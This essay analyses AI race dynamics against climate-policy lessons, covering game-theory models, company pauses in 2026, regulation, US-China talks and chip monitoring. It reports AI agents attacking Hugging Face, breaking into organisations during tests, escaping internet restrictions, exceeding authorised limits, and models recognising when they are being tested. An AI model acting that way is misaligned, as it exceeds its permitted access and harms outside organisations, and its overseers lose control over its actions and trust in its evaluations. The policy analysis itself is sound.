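In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, more rivals and more hostility between them increase the danger, as one would expect. More surprisingly, teams are always safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own. If teams do have some knowledge, it can be safer for them to know every team's capability than only their own, provided that enmity is low and capability matters little relative to risk-taking (a low µ).

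In the climate game, by contrast, countries that learned the damage was worse cut emissions somewhat more. They learned about the danger, whereas teams in the race model learn about one another's strength. Frontier developers already know a lot about one another's strength, since they publish test scores with every new AI model. The race model also leaves out repeated choices, caution that depends on a rival's caution, and harm to people outside the race.

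### When careful companies can trust each other

If companies can respond to each other, the race may become an assurance game, in which each prefers to be careful provided the others are. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, list five conditions that make cooperation likelier:

- Each company trusts the others to cooperate.
- All of them gain a lot if everyone is careful.
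- All of them lose a lot if nobody is.
- A careful company does not suffer much if a rival cheats.
- A company does not gain much by cheating careful rivals.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a more recent game with numerical payoffs, in which two companies race for about nine rounds on average. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) has language models play what appears to be the same game, and reports that a company moves forward 1 step in each round if it develops safely and 1.5 if it doesn't. A company that develops unsafely risks losing everything at the end. The table shows a company's expected payoff if each side sticks to one approach.

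| Risk of losing everything if always unsafe | Both safe | Safe, against an unsafe rival | Unsafe, against a safe rival | Both unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 59 | 5.4 | 85.1 | 47.6 |
| 70% | 59 | 5.4 | 36.5 | 20.4 |
| 95% | 59 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 3.4 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below about 51.5% and an assurance game between there and about 92.1%. Above that, being safe is better whatever the rival does.

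Executives who thought carelessness was more likely than not to ruin their own company would therefore have reason to cooperate. Few act as if the risk is that high. The percentages also cover only the company's own losses. If a careless model mostly harms hospitals, banks and people abroad, the harm is an externality, and the companies can remain in a prisoner's dilemma even when the danger to everyone else is enormous. In the experiment, players who fell behind were the ones who turned to unsafe development.

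*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) also accounts for the progress of safety research. In its model, two firms continuously choose how fast to develop, and the danger depends on how far their capabilities exceed what is known to be safe. When the danger is moderate, the firms can end up either racing or pacing themselves. If they pace themselves, the leader moves ahead by a chosen distance and then stops until safety research or its rival catches up. If the two firms are equally capable, both stop, unless they are already too far above the safe level, in which case they race.

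Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. But a race is still possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as the models. Two firms that agree about the danger could therefore race because each expects the other to.

### Alarm that everyone can see

People who want climate action often stay quiet because they think few others want it, but this seems less true of people at AI companies. In July 2026, employees published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Amodei adopted the phrase in his essay. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, known as recursive self-improvement, and that the Hugging Face attack had helped convince him that companies must slow down. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with the same access as an employee, that companies in democratic countries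 agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments then seek an agreement with China.

Within days, his main competitors publicly agreed with him. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to admit outside evaluators as well. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, posted "Dario is right". Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. The leaders' concern is now common knowledge, so pluralistic ignorance does not explain why they keep racing.

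They have not agreed on what to do about it. Neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan in his reply (Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*). Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). If he is right, holding back releases would limit misuse by customers but would do less about models that misbehave inside the company, as OpenAI's agents did.

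AI companies may not be legally allowed to agree to slow down development. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Antitrust law has already caused problems for the net-zero alliances of banks and insurers, and an agreement between rivals to release better products more slowly looks at least as suspicious.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows how hard it is to keep a promise that rivals have not made. The policy used to commit the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, and Semafor reported that under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change protects Anthropic from being the only company to stop. But if every company reserved the right to continue, none would be obliged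 to pause when a rival was close behind.

Critics doubt that the industry could restrain itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition drives companies into a race to the bottom, but observes that Anthropic was winning the race it complained about. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he adds that Amodei's worries had not led him to delay taking Anthropic public. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

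### Five pauses

Even so, both leading companies held back in 2026, which the simplest race model does not predict. The table lists the main cases, drawn from company statements and press reports.

| Reported | What the company did | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and held its largest planned training run until 28 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
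| August | Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier training for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests |
| September | OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models | An agent in training got past its internet restrictions |
| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits |
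| November | Anthropic put off training its next model until at least January | No incident, according to Amodei |

The reports differ on the third case. The Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

The first four cases fit the free-riding model better than they may seem to. A country that acts alone still makes the emissions cuts that pay for themselves. Similarly, a company whose models break into other people's computers risks lawsuits, investigations and lost customers, so it has its own reasons to stop and fix them. The companies also had no deal with each other. In August, when both had slowed down, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the moment to a caution flag in motor racing, but noted that no formal agreement made anyone slow down.

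The fifth case is harder to explain by immediate self-interest. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that no incident prompted the delay and that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, a six-week delay risked about half of it.

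Anthropic used the six-week pause to move dozens of engineers to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). But smaller research projects continued, which made up for some of the lost time. Stronger security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft, so part of the effort would have made sense even without concern for the public.

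OpenAI published a statement the same day. It proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raising that limit as safety methods improve. It also said that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check that claim. Both companies kept selling new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), and both companies said that they meant to slow down rather than halt.

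Anthropic will also now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. In the same essay, Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and rivals. Like the steelmaker, Anthropic supports a stricter rule for everyone than it follows on its own.

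### Money on several sides

Companies have already committed large sums to AI. After the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion that year, 77% more than in 2025, much of it in AI data centres. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised by listing its shares, UA.News reports. A data centre left idle by a pause in AI development still costs its owners money, as a closed coal plant does.

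A long halt would therefore badly damage these investments, while a duty to test models before release would cost comparatively little. Frontier developers can accept a lot of regulation without endangering their business, which may be why they are more divided over regulation than coal companies were over carbon prices.

AI companies and their investors fund political campaigns on several sides of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund started in August 2025, raised $125 million that year. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It supports one national set of rules instead of many state laws. Meta's own political groups support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour safety rules.

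The companies have also supported some laws. Anthropic endorsed California's main AI safety law before it passed in September 2025, and OpenAI called for compulsory national rules in September 2026. Amodei's November essay proposes five principles for a federal law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, and the government could block models that failed independent tests. Evaluators would work inside each company. The law would also set how long a company must wait, and what safety thresholds it must meet, before making its models more capable.

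Amodei admits that people have accused Anthropic of supporting rules because smaller competitors would struggle to comply with them. Two details of his proposal offer some evidence against this charge, since a company that only wanted protection would ask for the opposite of both. He wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have obeyed the safety law. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also opposes using a federal law to stop states from going further.

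Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Some critics want much stricter regulation. Democratic Congressman Greg Casar of Texas and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Mowshowitz agrees with most of the principles but thinks a careless company could game the required reports. He also finds that current evaluators have not received the full access companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect trade secrets.

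### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He sees the same problem between countries that his company faces with its rivals. He also thinks that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, so he might oppose a pause even if every country joined. Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would. The answer matters because someone who would stop if all others did is in an assurance game and needs a way to check that they have stopped. Someone who would continue regardless needs a different kind of argument.

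The leaders of the two countries ahead in AI have both reacted coolly to the idea of a slowdown. Romero reports that Trump replied to the September essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins". A Chinese newspaper, the Global Times, described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep American dominance. The newspaper had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips while asking China to cooperate on safety.

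The two governments have nevertheless started to talk. In late September they agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Trump administration prefers the term "superintelligence" to "artificial intelligence". They also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

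Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. President Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The new statement covers far more weapons, but neither account mentions a way to verify compliance.

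Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened its chip controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. At the summit, Trump said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

As with the Paris Agreement, both governments could join these agreements because joining required almost nothing that they did not already want to do. A warning channel is useful to each side whatever the other does, since neither wants to mistake a runaway AI system for an attack. An agreement to train models more slowly would be much harder, because each country would have to make a sacrifice that its rival could exploit.

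### Voluntary rules and binding ones

The US federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor and have a board committee oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It has one advantage over the climate alliance that banks formed, because the president has a great deal of informal power over companies that need federal contracts and permits. But he also says he will not let anyone stifle AI.

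Some binding laws also exist. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that sell the most capable general-purpose models in Europe must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Those duties began in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The law applies to American companies that want European customers, much as the EU's carbon border charge applies to foreign steel. In July 2026, however, the EU postponed the Act's separate rules on AI in sensitive uses such as hiring to December 2027 and August 2028.

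California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while Anthropic raised about $81 billion in November. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own separate policy. He expects companies to submit one document for the law and use another for real decisions. New York's RAISE Act, which has similar aims, takes effect in January 2027.

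The AI industry has tried to get rid of such state laws. In 2025 its allies in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, with no federal rules to replace the state ones, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Opponents of a state law can therefore lose badly even when they have far more money than its supporters.

Voters tend to reward governments more for relief after a disaster than for preventing one, and AI policy in 2026 followed a similar pattern. The accord and the dialogue with China both came within three months of the Hugging Face attack. Legislation takes longer, and a law that takes two years to pass and another to come into force may regulate models that nobody uses any more. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as slow-moving and writes that in four years models have gone from barely writing a line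 of working code to writing most of the code at large AI companies.

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, after Republican losses in the midterm elections, so a federal AI safety bill has a better chance of reaching a vote. Trump could still veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

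## Where AI risk differs from climate change, and what follows

AI developers and governments face many of the obstacles that have slowed climate policy, but some are weaker for AI and others are much stronger. A remedy could therefore fail for one problem and still work for the other. The table compares the two problems on nine features. The AI column covers severe accidents and misuse involving the most capable models, and experts dispute several of its entries.

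| | Climate change | Advanced AI | Coordination on AI is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Billions of emitters, nearly 200 governments | A handful of frontier developers, mostly in two countries | Easier, for now |
| Speed | Decades | Months to years | Harder, though the harm also comes sooner |
| Scientific agreement on the hazard | Strong | Weak | Harder |
| Harm to whoever causes it | Tiny share of the total | Possibly large | Easier |
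| Prize for moving first | Small | Possibly enormous | Harder |
| Military value | Limited | High | Harder |
| Checking compliance | Fairly easy | Easy for large data centres, hard for small ones | Harder |
| Safer substitute | Cheap for electricity and cars | None that wins on price | Harder, though many precautions cost little |
| Reversibility | Damage lasts for centuries but grows gradually | Ranges from a model its owner can delete to a permanent loss of control | Harder in the worst case |

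### Few players and a large prize

AI development is concentrated in the United States and China. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) reports that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%.

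In the treaty model described earlier, a self-enforcing agreement had at most three members. Such an agreement achieves almost nothing among 200 countries, but if only two countries matter, it can include both. With the same numbers, each country gets a payoff of 2 if they cooperate and 1.5 if the treaty collapses, so both have reason to stay.

Cheating is still tempting because a country that secretly makes only the cut it would make alone gets 2.5 until the other finds out and responds. Climate negotiators have decades to respond to a cheat. In AI, a lead of several months might settle the contest, in which case the threat of a later response would deter nobody.

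A country that burns more coal than its neighbours gets cheaper energy for a while, but it gains no lasting power over them. Many people in AI believe that whoever first builds a system far more capable than humans could dominate the world economy or end military competition. That belief is enough to make them race, even if it is wrong. Armies also want AI for hacking, intelligence and weapons, whereas a government can close its coal plants without disarming. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the British think tank Chatham House, concludes that rival powers cannot trust each other to limit military capabilities.

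Having few actors also makes each one more important. If a country with a tenth of the world's emissions refuses to cut them, the others can still prevent most of the damage. But if one of five AI developers releases a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, the other four cannot prevent the harm by being careful with their own models.

### Speed, evidence and exposure

The length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months, according to research that the UN panel cites. At those rates, the tasks would become 11 to 64 times as long in the two years it might take to pass a law.

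Speed does weaken one of the obstacles to climate action, because discounting matters much less over short periods. Even at 5.5%, the higher of the two rates compared earlier, $1 trillion of damage five years from now counts as $765 billion today. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* contrasts the greatest climate risks, which lie decades or centuries ahead, with the catastrophes that some AI experts expect within several years. If politicians believe those experts, they can't leave the problem to their successors.

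But many politicians don't believe them, and the evidence is weaker than for climate change. Climate scientists can measure the temperature, whereas AI researchers have no comparable measure of danger. The UN panel warns that models can memorise the answers to tests or recognise when someone is testing them. Nobody knows how capable a model would have to be before people lost control of it. The threshold experiments described earlier suggest that this kind of uncertainty badly damages cooperation.

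The best reason for optimism is that AI developers may suffer from their own mistakes. An oil company bears almost none of the damage from its emissions, whereas AI developers had their own reasons to pause after the incidents of 2026. If people permanently lost control of AI, the executives responsible would be among the victims. This gives them a personal interest in avoiding accidents, but much less interest in preventing misuse that harms only strangers.

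Developers cannot count on a cheap, safe substitute for unsafe AI. Cheap solar panels appealed even to people who did not care about the climate, but *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*, a 2023 essay, doubts that safe AI will ever be better value than unsafe AI. It also expects AI safety measures to cost very little compared with the trillions of dollars needed to rebuild the energy system. That is plausible for testing and security, but a long pause would have much greater downsides, especially because patients would wait longer for any new treatments that AI helps to find.

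Some mistakes with AI are easy to undo, since a company can withdraw a model that misbehaves. It can no longer do this once other people have downloaded or stolen the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Even a late cut in emissions helps limit climate change, because every additional tenth of a degree of warming does more harm, but there might be no remedy after a permanent loss of control over AI.

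### How far the comparison holds

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that climate cooperation gets easier with time. Countries start in a prisoner's dilemma, but as the damage accumulates, they come to value a stable climate more than anything they could gain by polluting. The dilemma then becomes an assurance game, in which each country prefers to cooperate if the others do. The essay argues that there is no such way out for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly everything people can. Using AI does not reduce the benefits left to compete for, the race to AGI might happen only once, and developers mostly cannot see their rivals' safety failures.

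The climate half of this argument is doubtful. Climate damage is already visible, yet emissions are still near their record high. In the ten-country model, worse damage led countries to cut emissions more, but it also widened the gap between what they did and what would have been best. Cooperation has become easier much more because of cheap solar panels than because of visible damage.

The AI half is stronger, but it depends on the winner staying in control. Suppose a developer values winning alone at 100, safe progress shared with its rivals at 60, and losing control at 0. If its rivals hold back, racing is the better choice only if the developer is more than 60% sure of staying in control. The essay concedes this is the best counterargument, and says the evidence would have to convince the people racing. The race may also have more than one round. In 2026 companies released new models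 every few months and sometimes paused, which gave their rivals repeated chances to respond.

People who think AI is easier to govern than the climate usually point to how few companies are involved. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner, counts a handful of frontier developers and a dozen or two states that matter. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of those chips. In this respect AI looks more like the CFC industry, with its twenty or so producers, than like fossil fuels.

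But a small industry also finds it easier to organise against regulation, as Olson's theory predicts. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* notes that many governments hesitate to regulate AI for fear of driving innovation abroad. This fear closely resembles the worry about carbon leakage. Governments must also want to use their control over chips. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, argues that no large AI power has a real incentive to propose an agreement the others could accept.

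Others find the comparison useful for explaining the problem but not for solving it. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* suggests that China and the United States may be even less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on emissions. It also observes most experts who compare the two fields want to copy the IPCC rather than the climate treaties. The 2023 essay takes a more hopeful lesson from climate policy, which is to build organisations patiently and change public opinion gradually. It assumed that the really serious risks would come in the medium and long term, but OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about three years later.

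The sceptics are right about remedies that need decades, such as waiting for a clean technology to become cheap. They are less convincing about treaty design, because the ozone treaty shows that a trade penalty can work when a product has few makers. The 2023 essay itself suggests that controls on nuclear weapons may be a better model than climate policy. But those controls had advantages that AI lacks. A nuclear power could retaliate after an attack, other countries could detect tests, and diplomats had decades to build trust.

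One climate lesson that does apply to AI is not to neglect adaptation, which countries can pursue without a treaty. Climate campaigners long treated adaptation, such as building flood defences, as surrender, and *Notes from the other existential risk* warns that people working on AI safety may repeat the mistake. A country that repairs its hospitals' software is better protected whatever other countries do, so it has no reason to free ride.

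### A scientific panel

Two bodies already try to do for AI what the IPCC does for the climate. One writes a regular review of research on general-purpose AI, which governments commissioned at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts decided its contents.

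The UN panel has closer ties to diplomacy. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess the evidence without recommending policies. They published a preliminary report in July 2026, days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The United Nations (2026) expects their first full report in 2027. Unlike the IPCC's summaries, neither body's text goes through line-by-line approval by governments. This lets the experts work faster, but it also makes their findings easier for a government to disown.

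The IPCC's early history suggests what such a panel can achieve. Scientists discussed the warming trend at meetings in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985, and the IPCC was founded in 1988. *How the global community can come together to understand AI’s risks*, published by the OECD's AI observatory, notes that no IPCC report said until 1995 that the evidence suggested a "discernible human influence on global climate". Governments had agreed on the climate convention three years earlier, with the IPCC's first report as common ground. But the reports did not change what a country could gain by leaving emissions cuts to others, and global emissions kept rising. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a campaigner says that their own movement spent years improving its graphs in the hope that facts alone would make people press for action.

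A panel on AI also has a harder job than the IPCC, which relies mostly on public and academic research. AI companies hold most of the data about their models and employ most of the experts. The OECD article reports that the share of new AI PhD graduates who stayed in academia fell from 42% in 2011 to under 20% in 2022. The UN panel says that government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

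A good panel could end honest disagreement about the facts and make it harder for governments to claim ignorance. Competition and free riding would remain. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, quotes the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio as saying that concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests largely dictate the speed and direction of AI development. Changing those incentives would probably require scientists to show where the danger begins, and the threshold experiments suggest that a rough estimate would not be enough.

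### What chip monitoring could detect

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which come from few suppliers and use a lot of electricity. Countries could therefore enforce a limit on training by monitoring the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three jobs: stopping known data centres from breaking the rules, making sure new chips go only to known data centres, and finding hidden chips.

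They think the first two are technically possible. Inspectors could work at each data centre, backed by tamper-proof cameras and by instruments that measure power use and network traffic. If the inspectors still could not tell what the chips were doing, they could require the owner to switch the chips off, as the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides. Tracking new chips is feasible because so few factories can make them.

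The weak point in monitoring AI chips is that small sites are easy to hide. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers, which look odd on such a small building. When a researcher trained software to recognise data centres in satellite images, it found every one above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

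Whether small hidden sites matter depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs. Existing proposals would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ calculations. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach each limit, assuming an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, roughly 40% of its maximum.

| Hidden chips | Would satellites reveal the site? | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁷ |
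|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | No | 9.5 months | 790 years |
| 1,000 | Probably not | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | Usually, unless someone disguises it | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | Very likely | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

Monitoring could probably enforce the looser limit, because anyone breaking it would have to hide a 100-megawatt site or wait years. The stricter limit would be much harder to enforce, since a site that looks like a hotel could reach it in a month. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, so a treaty would have to tighten its limit over time. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips might remain unaccounted for even after a determined search.

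People can expose projects that satellites miss. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that someone who split a project among many small sites would need many accomplices, any of whom might report it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists unsolved problems, including how to define an AI chip and whether highly capable AI could defeat the monitoring.

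Political objections may prevent verification before technical limits do. Wilkinson and colleagues say China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training methods. Measuring electricity use and network traffic reveals less, so it might be easier to accept. But inspectors inside data centres would still worry both governments' security services.

If monitoring worked, it would reduce the fear that rivals were cheating in secret. Countries and companies willing to hold back if others did could then do so. But governments could see that Canada was missing its Kyoto target, and Canada left the treaty anyway. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say what should happen after inspectors find a violation, a problem that climate negotiators never solved.

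### Cutting outsiders off from chips

A group of countries that agreed to limit AI training could punish outsiders by refusing to sell them advanced chips, chipmaking machines or computing time in members' data centres. Outsiders could not easily replace these. No other company matches ASML in chipmaking machines or TSMC in making advanced chips, and only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the fast memory that AI chips need.

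This penalty has two advantages over the tariffs in Nordhaus's climate club. It directly limits the dangerous activity, as the ozone treaty's ban on trading CFCs did, so it would do some good even if the outsider never joined. It would also leave most trade unaffected, though chip companies would lose sales.

The penalty would work best against smaller countries that wanted to attract AI companies with lax rules. It would therefore reduce AI's equivalent of carbon leakage and remove much of the incentive to stay outside the agreement. But it would not settle the rivalry between the United States and China. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, whatever China does about safety, so threatening to withhold them gives China little reason to join. To give China a reason, the United States would have to offer it more chips in return for limits that the United States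 could verify. Many Americans would see that as helping a rival, and China is trying to make its own chips so that it will not need the offer.

No one is well placed to impose the penalty on the United States either. American companies design most AI chips, and the allies that make the chips and the machines used to produce them depend on the United States for their defence. Poorer countries that rely on imported chips would have little choice but to obey, and might resent the rules as much as India resents the EU's carbon border charge. Guaranteeing members access to chips and data centres would make the agreement fairer, as the fund did for the ozone treaty.

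### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think that binding global rules on AI are nearly impossible under present conditions, and may become possible only after a crisis. They studied three earlier crises to see when a crisis makes binding global rules possible.

The 2008 financial crisis hit all the major economies at the same time. Experts understood how the panic spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the power to act. Afterwards, governments agreed on stricter capital rules for banks, known as Basel III, and set up the Financial Stability Board to watch for new dangers. Poorer countries had little say in these reforms.

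In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted hospitals across Britain and cost the National Health Service £92 million, although Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the authority to act or a plan ready.

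Covid-19 was far worse than either, with more than 7 million officially recorded deaths and a true toll probably several times higher. Yet it produced no strong system for handling the next pandemic. Governments argued about where the virus came from, many people distrusted the experts, and the World Health Organization could not enforce its advice.

On this evidence, a disaster's size matters less than whether the major powers all suffer, agree on the cause and have an institution ready to act. This reading is reasonable, but three cases chosen by the researchers cannot show which condition matters most. The paper also cites climate change as a warning that even a global crisis may produce commitments that are too weak.

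The Hugging Face attack most resembles WannaCry. Investigators soon knew what had happened, but the damage was small and mostly American. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes a familiar reaction, in which people were shocked, heard that it was only a test with the safeguards switched off, and moved on to other news. It cites the writer Roman Krznaric, who argues that a crisis brings rapid change only when a disruptive movement and ready-made ideas accompany it. Governments responded more than this account suggests, with a voluntary accord and a US–China warning channel, but neither limits how capable companies may make their models. A worse incident might not help if one country suffered most of the harm and blamed another country's model.

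Wilkinson and colleagues recommend drafting treaties in advance, giving government AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, testing ways to shut models down and setting up hotlines between governments. They point out that the United States and others had a draft amendment on HFCs ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016.

A crisis makes the harm visible immediately, which can overcome voters' and politicians' tendency to neglect prevention. But companies can still weaken the new rules once attention fades, as American utilities did with state clean energy laws. Waiting for a crisis is also risky, because the first serious one might be impossible to recover from. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves call their approach second-best.

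Some of the preparation has to start before any crisis. A draft treaty can still be useful after years in a ministry, but if companies sell chips without registering them in the meantime, inspectors may not be able to find those chips later.
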